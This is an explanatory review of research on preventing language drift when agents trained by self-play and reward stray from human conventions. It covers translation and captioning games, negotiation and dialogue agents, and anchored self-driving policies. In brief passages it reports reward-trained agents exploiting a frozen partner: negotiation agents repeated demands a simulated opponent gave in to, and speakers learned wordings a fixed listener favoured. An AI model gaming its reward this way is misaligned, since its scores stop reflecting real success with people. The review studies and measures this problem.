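A larger test used the translation game, in which the speaker translates French into English and the listener translates that English into German. During reward training, the agents see only French sentences and their German translations. Nothing in this training requires the English to stay readable, so the German BLEU score measures task success and the English BLEU score measures drift. Both networks first learned to translate using a general collection of translated text, but the game used picture captions.

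| Training | German (task) | English (language) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reward training | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Reward and human data in every update | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at its starting level and reached the highest German score, slightly ahead of supervised self-play. The experiment doesn't compare two alternating schedules, because supervised self-play added the two training losses together at every step. The reported scores come from the point in each run where the German was best, so they don't show what would have happened later.

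The protection lasted only while the cycles continued. When the researchers stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went on with ordinary reward training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving.

In a small study, 22 people compared pairs of English translations. When they could see the French original, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from reward-only training in 88% of comparisons. They preferred them to translations from supervised self-play in 63%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The judges only compared translations and didn't have to use them, so the study is weak evidence of whether the agents could work with people.

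### Adding human data to the teacher

In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), the same researchers trained agents on the translation game for longer and found a separate weakness in each method. Supervised self-play, again with both losses in every update, held the English score steady until around 150,000 steps, when the score suddenly collapsed. The collapse was reproducible, and a comparison that ended at 100,000 steps would have missed it.

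Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but it was much worse at predicting human translations. Its English still scored as likely under a language model, so the sentences could look natural but differ from how a person would have translated the French.

The combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning, brings human data into the teacher's training. The teacher now minimises

task loss + α × loss on human data

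where α sets the weight of the human examples and was 0.5 in the main experiment. The student still imitates only the teacher. Across five random seeds, this version avoided the late collapse and finished with the highest English score, while its German score was about the same as that of the other two methods. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning did, though not as well as supervised self-play.

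To find the cause of the collapse, Lu and colleagues compared the gradients, which are the directions in which each loss would move the speaker's weights. Early in supervised self-play, the gradients for the task and for the human data were unrelated on average. They began to point in opposite directions around the time the English score collapsed, but this did not happen in the combined method. Lu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the general text and the picture captions made the two losses conflict, but they say the exact mechanism is unclear. The conflict could also be a result of drift that had some other cause. Giving more weight to the human data only delayed the collapse, and it lowered the German score.

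Where human data enters the cycle also matters. Lu and colleagues tried adding it to the messages the student imitates instead of to the teacher's training. Results then depended heavily on the proportion of human data, training was unstable, and even the best setting fell short of the combined method. This may be because the student has to imitate two kinds of English at once.

Running 200,000 steps on the researchers' hardware took 24 hours with either the combined method or supervised self-play, 18 hours with seeded iterated learning, and 17 hours with reward training alone. Most of the extra time therefore comes from processing the human data.

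### Resetting the weights

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, replaced the imitation phase with a much cheaper operation. During reward training, the program keeps a running average of the network's weights. If θ stands for the current weights and θ̄ for the average, then after every update

θ̄ ← (1 − η) θ + η θ̄

where η is slightly below 1. After a set number of updates, the program replaces the current weights with the average, then replaces the average with the original pretrained weights. Training continues from there. The method needs no human examples after pretraining and no separate period of imitation.

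Noukhovitch and colleagues tested periodic resets on the translation game with larger networks, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Each run lasted 50,000 updates, with a reset every 23,000. They compared resets with other methods, including a KL penalty, which grows as the speaker's word probabilities depart from those of a fixed language model.

| Training | German (task) | English (language) |
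| --- | --- | --- |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Reward and human data in every update | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset came within 0.3 points of the best German score, and its English was no worse than the pretrained speaker's. It also used a KL penalty, with one-fiftieth of the weight used in the KL-penalty run.

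The final scores may overstate how well Elastic Reset works, because the second reset came at 46,000 updates and the agents had only 4,000 more in which to drift. To avoid depending on a single endpoint, Noukhovitch and colleagues also plotted the best English score that each method reached at every level of German. Elastic Reset scored highest at every level it reached. But a run of 50,000 updates is much shorter than the 150,000 steps after which supervised self-play collapsed in the earlier experiments, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods would fail later.

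It is also unclear why the resets work. The researchers describe the average as a model between the current network and the original one, but they set η to 0.99, so the last 300 updates supply about 95% of the average. After 23,000 updates, the original weights contribute practically nothing. Under the published formula, each reset therefore replaces the network with a smoothed average of its recent weights. Even so, the English score jumped back up at the first reset. Smoothing may cancel out erratic changes from reward training, or the program may have updated the average less often than the formula implies.

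The poor result for seeded iterated learning is a bigger problem for the earlier work. Noukhovitch and colleagues tuned the method extensively and corresponded with its inventors, but it still did worse than plain reward training on both scores, and its English score varied widely between runs. The original experiments used small recurrent networks and a smooth approximation that passed the listener's error back to the speaker. The later ones used six-layer Transformers and estimated the speaker's updates from sampled messages, which is noisier. Either change could explain the failure, so until someone tests them separately, the original result is best read as a finding about one training setup.

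Elastic Reset's advantage was smaller in a second task, where GPT-2 (117 million parameters) had to complete film reviews as positively as possible. On positivity, as scored by a second network, Elastic Reset averaged 0.611 and the standard method with a KL penalty averaged 0.596, each with a margin of error of about 0.02. Their perplexities on real reviews were 33.32 and 33.45, respectively. Both differences were within the margins of error. People did not judge the output in either task.

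### Which settings have had a fair comparison?

In a fair comparison, every schedule would get the same human data, number of updates and amount of tuning, and would run long enough for late failures to appear. None of these experiments meets all four conditions, but the evidence is much better for some settings than for others.

| Setting | How researchers chose or compared it | Strength of the evidence |
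| --- | --- | --- |
| Going back to human data or stopping | Same captions, image game | Good for listeners, in one game |
| Freezing the speaker | Never, always or half the time, in the image game | Fair, but small effects and no test of the speaker |
| Freezing the partner | Lewis and colleagues saw drift without it | No figures |
| Length of blocks | Full sweep for seeded iterated learning in a toy game; a few lengths elsewhere | Weak outside the toy game |
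| Ratio of supervised to self-play updates | One value of q in the image game; one ratio in the negotiation study | Chosen by hand |
| Time between resets | A minimal search | Largely chosen by hand |

The most important gap in the evidence is the ratio of supervised to self-play updates, because the published choices differ widely. In the image game, choosing the update type at random produced three supervised updates for every self-play update, while the negotiation study made one supervised update for every four reward updates. The ratio was therefore twelve times higher in the image game, but update counts alone are a poor guide to the weight given to human data when step sizes differ. A useful experiment would vary the ratio while holding the step sizes and the total number of supervised updates fixed.

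In the translation game, freezing the speaker preserved its English but lowered German BLEU by about 5 points in the 2020 experiments and 2.4 in the 2023 experiments, compared with reward training that updated both networks. The frozen speakers had no later supervised updates, so these figures don't measure the effect of freezing within an alternating schedule. They do show that a speaker may need to adapt to a new kind of text, and that its original English may not be the best for the task.

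Of these comparisons, only the negotiation study tested its agents with people, and it used a single schedule. Its reward-trained agent gained 1.7 points with a simulated partner but lost 0.4 with people, so a ranking of schedules based on simulated partners or BLEU scores could change with human partners.

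## What happens when every update serves both goals, or the language model is frozen?

Combining reward and imitation in every update reduces language drift, but people can still find the resulting messages harder to understand than those of an agent that only imitated. In a 2020 experiment with human listeners, every speaker whose language model kept learning from the reward did worse than a speaker that had only learned to caption pictures. The best speakers kept the language model frozen and used the reward to choose among its sentences.

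### One loss instead of two phases

A combined loss adds the two goals together:

total loss = task loss + α × imitation loss

With the weight α at zero, this is plain self-play, and at very high values it is close to pure imitation.

Alternating updates can have almost the same effect. Suppose a cycle has l self-play updates with step size η₁, followed by m supervised updates with step size η₂. If all the steps are small, the network ends the cycle close to where a combined loss would have taken it with

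α = (m × η₂) / (l × η₁)

For the 2017 negotiation study, this gives (1 × 0.5) / (4 × 0.1), or very roughly α = 1.25. The match no longer holds when the blocks are long, because the agents may have changed many words before the supervised updates begin.

Training on a combined loss settles where the gradients from the two goals cancel out, so the agents may do slightly worse on each goal. In the four-word game they don't have to sacrifice either one, because the human code also earns the full reward. But agents that have already settled on a private code can get stuck with it, because changing one word lowers their reward and a small α may not offset the drop.

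In the translation game, where English is the intermediate language between French and German, *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* compares three values of the weight α. At 0.1, German BLEU was about 27.5, but the English drifted. A weight of 1 stopped the drift and left German BLEU at about 27.4, while a weight of 5 lowered it to 24.7. The paper describes this as a trade-off between task and language, but raising α from 0.1 to 1 barely changed the German score. The runs were too short to show the late collapse that Lu and colleagues later found with this method.

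### How a few observed actions can select a convention

Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich used a combined loss for a different purpose in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. Their agent will join a group that already has a convention, and it has a few recorded examples of what members of the group did in particular situations. There are too few examples to learn the task from, but they may be enough to show which convention the group uses. Training maximises

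expected reward + λ × Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a, π is the agent's policy, and λ plays the same role as α.

The argument for this method relies on basins of attraction. When two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other's current policy, where they end up depends on where they start. The basin of a convention is the set of starting policies that lead to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich start from a random policy, replace its action with the recorded one in every situation the data covers, and then let the players adapt as before.

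They prove that this can only help, provided that the players always settle eventually and that the game has a property they call Markov strategic complements: when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply moves closer too, or at least no further away. The proof has two steps:

1. Take a starting policy that already leads to the group's convention. Overwriting some of its actions with the group's own moves it closer to the convention, so each best reply also stays at least as close, and the players still end up there.
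2. Take a starting policy that leads elsewhere, and replace its actions with the group's, one situation at a time. By the end, the policy is the group's own, so at some point a single replacement must have moved it into the basin. An observation of that one situation would have been enough to change the outcome from the policy just before it.

The theorem covers data used only at the start. Enforcing imitation throughout training can create stable outcomes that the original game did not have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally they all end up choosing the same letter. If one agent has to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them gains by switching. In theory, λ should therefore fade to zero, but Lerer and Peysakhovich kept it at 1 and saw no sign of such outcomes.

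They tested the method in three games. In the first, ten agents drive around a grid to reach their goals and lose points for collisions. Across 20 runs of plain self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent trained with self-play and only 20 observations, two for each driver, fitted in well with nine drivers from an existing group. An agent that imitated the same 20 observations without self-play did not learn to drive.

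In the second game, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, which only has to learn three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn how to move, but self-play with a fairly small number of observations worked well.

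The third game gives the strongest result. Two agents can each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. Hunting alone earns nothing, so agents that learn together settle for collecting plants, and none of the plain self-play runs discovered joint hunting. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, the new agent often learned to hunt.

The method assumes that partners have already settled on a stable convention, and all the partners in these tests were networks that had. People don't always agree on a convention, and a handful of observations from people with different habits could suggest several.

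In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) tried to reduce the number of observations further by adding a third loss term that uses unpaired data, meaning messages recorded without the situations that prompted them. A second network learns to tell the agent's messages from the group's, and the agent is rewarded when that network mistakes its messages for the group's. Across three tasks, this usually matched the older method with about half as many paired observations. With no paired observations, the agent could learn the overall pattern of messages but not what each one meant.

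In the four-word game, for example, a speaker can assign words to objects in 4⁴ = 256 ways if it may reuse words. Knowing that people use all four words equally often reduces these to 24, but those are the perfect codes, which self-play would have found anyway. Unpaired messages help more when people use some messages much more often than others, or when there are far more situations than messages.

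### Rewarding fluent English does not preserve its meaning

Human language can also enter the reward itself. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, introduced the translation game and gave the French-to-English agent this reward:

log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(picture | English)

The first term measures how well the second agent produces the correct German from the English message. The second term is a language model's score, which is high for ordinary English sentences. The third term comes from a network trained to match captions with pictures, and is high when the English fits the photograph that the French sentence describes. None of the terms requires an English translation of the French, although the third requires a picture for every sentence.

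| Training | German (task) | English (language) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reward training | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Task reward only | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Task reward and picture score | 26.2 | 14.2 |
| Task reward and language model | 26.9 | 21.6 |
| Task reward, language model and picture score | 27.9 | 23.7 |

The scores are BLEU averages over three runs. The language model in this table was trained on Wikipedia. Adding it to the reward recovered most of the lost English, but mainly the grammar. Lee and colleagues counted how often the agent used the same words as a human translator. With the language model in the reward, the share of matching articles and similar words rose from 57% to 72%. The share rose only from 38% to 39% for nouns and from 17% to 18% for verbs, and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. Adding the picture score raised it to 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives.

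In one run without either constraint, the agents used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child". The German was often still correct, because the second agent had learned the new meaning. A language model does little to prevent such swaps, since a sentence about a punk sitting on a rock is good English. Lee and colleagues saw a few swaps with the language model in the reward and none once they added the picture score.

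The case for pictures is weaker than the word counts suggest. The 2-point gain in English BLEU is about as large as the variation between runs. The significance test compared individual sentences from one typical run of each method, so it doesn't account for that variation. Replacing the Wikipedia language model with one trained on picture captions raised the English score to 25.1 without any pictures, a larger gain than the picture score gave. Still, the picture score raised the average with all four language models Lee and colleagues tried, including one trained on all the available text. They didn't ask people to read the messages.

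### Letting the reward change a captioning network

Lazaridou and colleagues compared most of these approaches in their game with pairs of cartoon scenes and tested every speaker with people. They had about 10,000 scenes, each with around six human captions. The results below come from the difficult half of the test, in which the two scenes look alike.

The base speaker is a captioning network that receives only the target scene, so it can't tailor its captions to distinguish the target from the other scene. To measure how much this matters, the researchers had people play both roles, with the speaker choosing among existing captions of the target. Listeners picked the right scene 81% of the time when the speaker couldn't see the other scene, and 97% when the speaker could. Choosing better among ordinary captions could therefore improve accuracy a lot, though each figure comes from only 50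 rounds.

The researchers then used the reward to improve the captioning network in two ways. Reward fine-tuning drops the imitation loss and trains the network only on success in the game, with or without a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original network. The other method trains on the reward and imitation losses together, with a weight of 0.1 or 1 on imitation.

| Speaker | With the listener it trained with | With people |
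| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only, no human data | 98% | 50% |
| Reward fine-tuning | 82% | 62% |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Combined loss, imitation weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% |
| Combined loss, imitation weight 1 | 90% | 69% |
| Captioning only | 77% | 78% |
| Frozen captioning network, product-of-experts reranker | 92% | 81% |
| Frozen captioning network, noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 86% |

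The four speakers that let the reward change the captioning network scored between 62% and 71% with people, while the plain captioning network, which had learned nothing from the game, scored 78%. With the agent listener, however, both combined-loss speakers beat plain captioning by a wide margin, so a researcher who looked only at the agents' scores would have chosen the wrong method.

Increasing the imitation weight tenfold made the messages more fluent, as measured by a language model, but made no clear difference to how well people used them. Each human score comes from 400 judgments, which leaves a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, so 71% and 69% are effectively the same. Only two weights were tested, so another might work better.

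Human listeners judged the fine-tuned and combined-loss speakers in a separate session from plain captioning and the rerankers. The two sets of scores are therefore less directly comparable than they appear in the table, although a difference between sessions would have to be large to reverse the ranking.

### Choosing sentences instead of changing words

The last two speakers in the table add a small network, the reranker, to a frozen captioning network. The captioning network proposes 20 captions for the target, and the reranker takes both scenes as input and learns from the reward which caption to send. The reward updates only the reranker, so it can't alter how the captioning network uses words.

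The noisy-channel reranker scores each caption s as

p(target | s, both scenes) × p(s | target)

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after hearing a caption. The second is how likely the captioning network is to produce that caption. Suppose both scenes show Mike in a hat, but only the target has a tent. The captioning network gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Mike is by the tent" 0.4. The speaker estimates that listeners would pick the target 50% of the time after the first caption and 95% after the second. Multiplying the two factors gives scores of 0.30 and 0.38, so the speaker prefers the more informative caption even though it is less probable under the captioning network.

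The product-of-experts reranker learns its preference for each caption directly, without estimating what a listener would do. It scored 81% with people, which was not clearly better than plain captioning, while the noisy-channel reranker's 86% was. The difference between the rerankers may be partly chance, but a speaker would plausibly be easier to understand if it chose captions based on how a listener is likely to interpret them.

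Besides using a frozen language model, the rerankers had the advantage of receiving both scenes as input. The fine-tuned speakers received only the target and learned about the other scene indirectly, through the reward. Part of the 17-point gap between fine-tuning with a KL penalty and the noisy-channel reranker therefore comes from this extra information. That difference in input doesn't explain why fine-tuning did worse than plain captioning, which also received only the target.

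A reranker's output can only be as good as the sentences it chooses from. In one example, the tent was on the ground, but the product-of-experts version sent "the tent is in the tree", a sentence the frozen network had proposed. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to work poorly with a more general language model, such as GPT-2, because few of the model's 20 suggestions might suit the situation.

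### True captions with a private meaning

To test for pragmatic drift, the researchers had the product-of-experts reranker choose among human captions of the target instead of among the network's proposals. They then trained more and more of the two agents on the reward, starting with the reranker and then adding the networks that process the pictures.

| Parts that learned from the reward | With the listener it trained with | With people |
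| --- | --- | --- |
| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and the speaker's picture network | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both agents' picture networks | 96% | 88% |

The gap between agent and human listeners shifted by 12 points because the agents improved by 8 points and the people got worse by 4.

The speaker had up to five true captions for each scene, so its choice among them could carry information. For example, if it tended to choose "Mike has a hat" for darker pictures and "Mike is smiling" for brighter ones, a listener trained alongside it could learn this pattern and use it to find the target, even when both captions were true of both scenes.

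People still succeeded in 88% of rounds, so their loss was small, but it appeared under the study's tightest restriction on wording. Freezing the language therefore prevents the agents from inventing new words or misusing old ones, but not from agreeing privately on when to use them.

### Training with a listener that does not adapt

Two agents can form a private agreement only if they adapt to each other, so the researchers also tried a fixed listener. They trained it on human captions chosen to distinguish the target, picking the caption that shared the fewest words with captions of the other scene. They then froze the listener and used it only to supply rewards.

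As an independent test, the fixed listener was a good stand-in for people. For example, the speaker with an imitation weight of 0.1 scored 94% with the adapting listener it had trained with, but 71% with both the fixed listener and the human listeners. The researchers then retrained four of the speakers with the fixed listener as their partner.

| Speaker | People, after training with an adapting listener | People, after training with the fixed listener | The fixed listener, after training with it |
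| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Combined loss, imitation weight 0.1 | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 86% | 87% | 88% |

Three of the four speakers did better with people, though the noisy-channel reranker gained only one point. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that a fixed listener helps the weaker models, but the score of the combined-loss speaker, which was among the weakest, fell slightly.

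The fixed listener also predicted human understanding less accurately after the speakers had trained with it. Before retraining, the combined-loss speaker scored similarly with the listener and with people, but afterwards it scored 80% with the listener and 68% with people. The listener could not learn a private code, but the speaker could still learn which wordings this network responded to. The negotiation agents of 2017 had exploited their frozen partner in a similar way. Researchers who train speakers with a fixed listener therefore need a different listener for testing.

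### Rewarding the choice of what to say

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, had already separated reward training from word choice in longer conversations. Their agent first chooses an internal code, which in the best versions is ten numbers with 20 possible values each. A second network, the decoder, turns the code into a sentence. Both parts learn from human dialogues, then the decoder is frozen and the reward changes only how the agent chooses codes. Unlike a reranker, the agent chooses what to say before the decoder generates any sentences.

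In the 2017 negotiation game, the agent with the frozen decoder scored 7.3 points with a simulated partner, close to the 7.6 of an agent whose reward training changed its words directly. The word-level agent also made supervised updates, in the same ratio as in the original study, but its perplexity on human dialogue still rose from 5.2 to 8.2, compared with a rise from 5.4 to 6.1 for the frozen-decoder agent. Across all the test negotiations, the frozen-decoder agent used 202 different messages and the word-level agent used only five, because it had learned that the simulated partner gave in to repeated demands for the hat and the ball.

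The second task was to answer travellers' requests for things like trains. An automatic check counted a conversation as successful if the agent supplied all the requested information. Both methods raised the success rate to about 79%. But the word-level agent, this time trained without supervised updates, did it by listing train numbers and places in no sensible order, and its BLEU score against human replies fell from 18.9 to 1.4. One supervised update for every 100 reward updates improved its wording but limited its success.

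Freezing the decoder didn't fully protect the language either, as BLEU fell from 19.1 to 12.8. Some of that drop may be harmless, since a more helpful reply can differ from what the person wrote. But reward training can also favour codes that rarely came up in the human dialogues, and the decoder has had little training in turning those into sentences. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is why another version of their agent that used continuous values instead of a fixed set was unstable in reward training.

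## How much human data is needed to hold self-play near human conventions?

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that thirty minutes of recorded driving was enough to make self-play agents cause two-thirds fewer collisions. However, the agents met only recorded or simulated traffic. The researchers who tested similar agents with people, in two games, trained them on large collections of human games and did not check whether fewer games would be enough.

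All these agents learn with an anchor policy, a model fitted to human behaviour and then frozen. Each agent chooses its actions with its own network, and training penalises choices that depart from the anchor's. The anchor never acts, unlike a frozen captioning network, which generates the agent's sentences.

### Fitting the anchor and freezing it

The method has two stages. In the first, researchers record what people did in many situations and use supervised updates to train a network τ, which predicts the action a that a person would take in situation s. In the second stage they freeze τ and train the agent's policy π through self-play to maximise

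expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Lazaridou and colleagues had used the same kind of penalty on captions. The KL divergence in it is

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / τ(a | s)]

It is zero when the agent and the anchor choose every action with the same probability.

Unlike a combined loss on recorded examples, the penalty applies in every situation the agents reach during self-play, because the anchor gives probabilities even for situations that nobody recorded. But an anchor fitted to little data may extrapolate badly to those situations.

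### What the penalty does to one decision

Suppose the agent faces a single decision in which each action a has a fixed value Q(a). It has to choose probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)]

At the best choice, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(a) must therefore be the same constant c for every action:

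Q(a) − λ log [π(a) / τ(a)] − λ = c

Solving for π(a), and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

The agent starts from the anchor's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the action's value. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula for the card game Hanabi. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses an iterative version for the board game Diplomacy. The noisy-channel reranker for captions has the same form, with λ equal to 1 and the log of the listener's estimated success as the value.

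For example, suppose the anchor gives the human convention a probability of 90% and a private code 10%, and the private code yields 0.1 more reward. The odds for the human convention are then 9 × exp(−0.1 / λ). With a weight of λ = 0.1, the odds are 9 × 0.368, or about 3.3 to 1, so the human convention keeps 77% of the probability. With λ = 0.02, the odds fall to 0.06 to 1, and it keeps only 6%. The last column of the table shows the same decision with a more confident anchor.

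| Penalty weight λ | Both pay the same | Private code pays 0.1 more | Private code pays 0.1 more, anchor at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 77% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 6% | 40% |

When both conventions earn the same reward, the value factors cancel and the human convention keeps 90% at any positive weight. This case matters most for conventions, because all 24 codes in the four-word game earn the full reward. In principle, a very small penalty is enough to break the tie, but in practice noise in the reward updates may overwhelm it.

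With the 90% anchor, the private code becomes the more likely choice once the weight drops below 0.1 / log 9, or about 0.046. An agent that always takes its most probable action would switch at that point from always using the human convention to never using it.

The formula assumes fixed values, but in self-play an action's value depends on what the partner does. If the partner has already settled on a private code, the human word may have a value of 0 and the private word a value of 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the human word then keeps only about 0.04% of the probability. The penalty, like a small α in a combined loss, may be too weak to undo an established code, which is a good reason to apply it from the start of self-play.

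### The same penalty in the other direction

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the 2026 driving study uses the opposite direction, KL(τ ‖ π), so the formula above does not apply to it. KL(π ‖ τ) mainly penalizes an agent for doing things people almost never do, whereas KL(τ ‖ π) mainly penalizes it for almost never doing things people often do.

Because the anchor is frozen, minimising KL(τ ‖ π) is equivalent to minimising −Σ τ(a | s) log π(a | s), which is the imitation loss with the anchor's probabilities in place of a recorded action. The driving method is therefore close to the combined loss, except that its examples come from the anchor, in whatever situations the agents reach.

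For the same decision, the reversed penalty gives π(a) = λ τ(a) / (c − Q(a)), where c again makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the 90% anchor and a bonus of 0.1 for the private code, the human convention has a probability of 68% at a weight of 0.1 and 18% at 0.02. If both conventions earn the same reward, it stays at 90%. Both directions of the penalty break ties in favour of the human convention, but a given weight doesn't have the same strength in each.

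### Thirty minutes of data and 63 years of practice

Cornelisse and colleagues fitted anchors to 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic scenes recorded by sensor-equipped cars. These sets amount to roughly 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. From each scene they used only the path of the recording car, which an expert drove by hand, because the paths of the surrounding cars are noisier. The "human convention" here is therefore the driving style of Waymo's own drivers.

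The agents then learned from scratch by self-play, with one policy controlling all the road users in a scene. They earned 1 point for reaching their destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward had no terms for lanes, safe distances or right of way. The penalty had a weight of 0.075. Training ran for 20 billion simulated steps of a tenth of a second, which is about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

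In the main test, each agent drove the recording car through 10,000 new scenes while everyone else followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it.

| Human data for the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain self-play) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
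| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, and 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. The published margins are 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the last three rows are effectively equal on this measure. Total collisions kept falling slightly.

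The remaining collisions were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each crash would change the agent's speed. Serious injury becomes much more likely when the change exceeds 15 miles per hour. The estimated change was above that threshold in 23.3% of at-fault crashes after plain self-play and in 2.0% with the anchor.

Most of the difference seems to come from haste. Plain self-play agents finished a scene in 38 steps on average, while anchored agents took 64. Training discounts future reward, so an agent with no other guidance hurries to its destination. The researchers also say the anchored agents leave more room and give way at junctions, but they base this on watching the recordings.

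Neither self-play nor human data works well alone. The 30-minute anchor, driving by itself, completed only 37% of the replay tests without colliding or leaving the road. SMART, a stronger imitation method, caused at-fault collisions in 12.5% of scenes with 30 minutes of data and in 1.6% with the full 52 days. Self-play supplied the driving skill, so the human data only had to influence which competent way of driving was chosen.

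The 30-minute figure leaves out some of the human information used in training. Every training scene also takes its road map, starting positions and destinations from real traffic, and Cornelisse and colleagues used up to 50,000 scenes, drawn from 125 hours of recordings. With a 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14% after self-play in ten scenes to 0.7% after self-play in 50,000. A developer with half an hour of driving data and only a few mapped streets should not expect the published result.

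### What got worse

Ten minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions but raised the total from 2.7% to 3.9%, because collisions that were not the agent's fault (the total minus at-fault collisions) rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. Many of these may be rear-end collisions, since the anchored agents drive more slowly and recorded cars cannot brake in response. In real traffic, the driver behind might have stopped in time. But the 10-minute agent may also have slowed down where a person would not, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

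Agents trained with any amount of human data also left the road more often, in 1.1% to 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6% for plain self-play. With 30 minutes of data, this increase cancelled out the reduction in collisions. The two failure rates add up to 3.4%, compared with 3.3% without human data.

The agents may be copying the anchor's mistakes. They may also be reproducing small errors in the data or the maps, in which case the rise may be less worrying than it looks. The second explanation has some support: when Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' recorded actions in the simulator, rounded to the steps available to the agents, the cars left the road in 1.2% of cases.

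The researchers also tested the agents on the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths. Agents trained with anchors fitted to at least 30 minutes of data had at-fault collision rates of 2.1% to 2.8%, compared with 4.9% for plain self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their agents kept the same lead over SMART on these scenes, but the at-fault rates were nearly equal, at 2.7% for SMART with the full dataset and 2.6% for the 30-minute agent. The 30-minute agent finished far more drives, with a success rate of 93% against SMART's 43%.

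### Recorded drivers do not react

A recorded car follows its path whatever the agent does. It doesn't react by braking, hesitating, waving the agent through or exploiting the agent's caution, so a replay test can show whether an agent fits in with recorded human traffic, but not whether people would interact well with it. No live drivers took part in the study.

The researchers also trained agents directly against the replays, with one learner in each scene surrounded by recorded traffic. These agents had an at-fault rate of 0.2% to 0.3% with replays, compared with 0.6% to 0.8% for the best anchored agents. When the replay-trained agents drove among copies of themselves, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%. The anchored self-play agents, given at least 30 minutes of data, had a total collision rate of 0.2% or less among their own copies.

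Cornelisse and colleagues take this as a sign that partners who react and change during training make an agent more robust. The result also shows that a low score with replays is weak evidence, because an agent can learn to pass safely through traffic that never responds and still be worse with drivers that do. The comparison doesn't settle which agent would be better with people, because the drivers that responded were copies of an agent.

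A second set of tests used simple reactive drivers, which follow their lane and adjust their speed to keep a safe gap from the car in front. On the 200 hard scenes, at-fault collisions with these drivers fell from 3.8% without human data to 2.8% with 30 minutes of it, but were 3.6% with 3 hours. With replays on the same scenes, they fell from 4.9% to 2.6% with 30 minutes and 2.8% with 3 hours. The anchor's benefit was smaller and less consistent when the other cars reacted, although a rule for keeping distance only roughly approximates a human driver.

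### Earlier anchored drivers

The idea and the 30 minutes of data both come from Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They used the same direction of penalty and fitted the anchor to 200 scenes. Their simulator was much slower, so the agents practised in only those scenes. In 10,000 new scenes with recorded traffic, the collision rate fell from 27.3% with plain self-play to 14.7% with the anchor, and the share of cars that reached their destination rose from 67.4% to 76.3%. Cars with the anchor again left the road more often, in 9.3% of cases compared with 7.0% for plain self-play.

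These rates are much higher than the 2026 rates. The tests differ because the 2024 agents drove a randomly chosen car, but both studies used the same amount of human driving data for the anchor. The later study had 250 times as many training scenes and over 100 times as many simulated steps, so most of the improvement probably comes from practice rather than human data.

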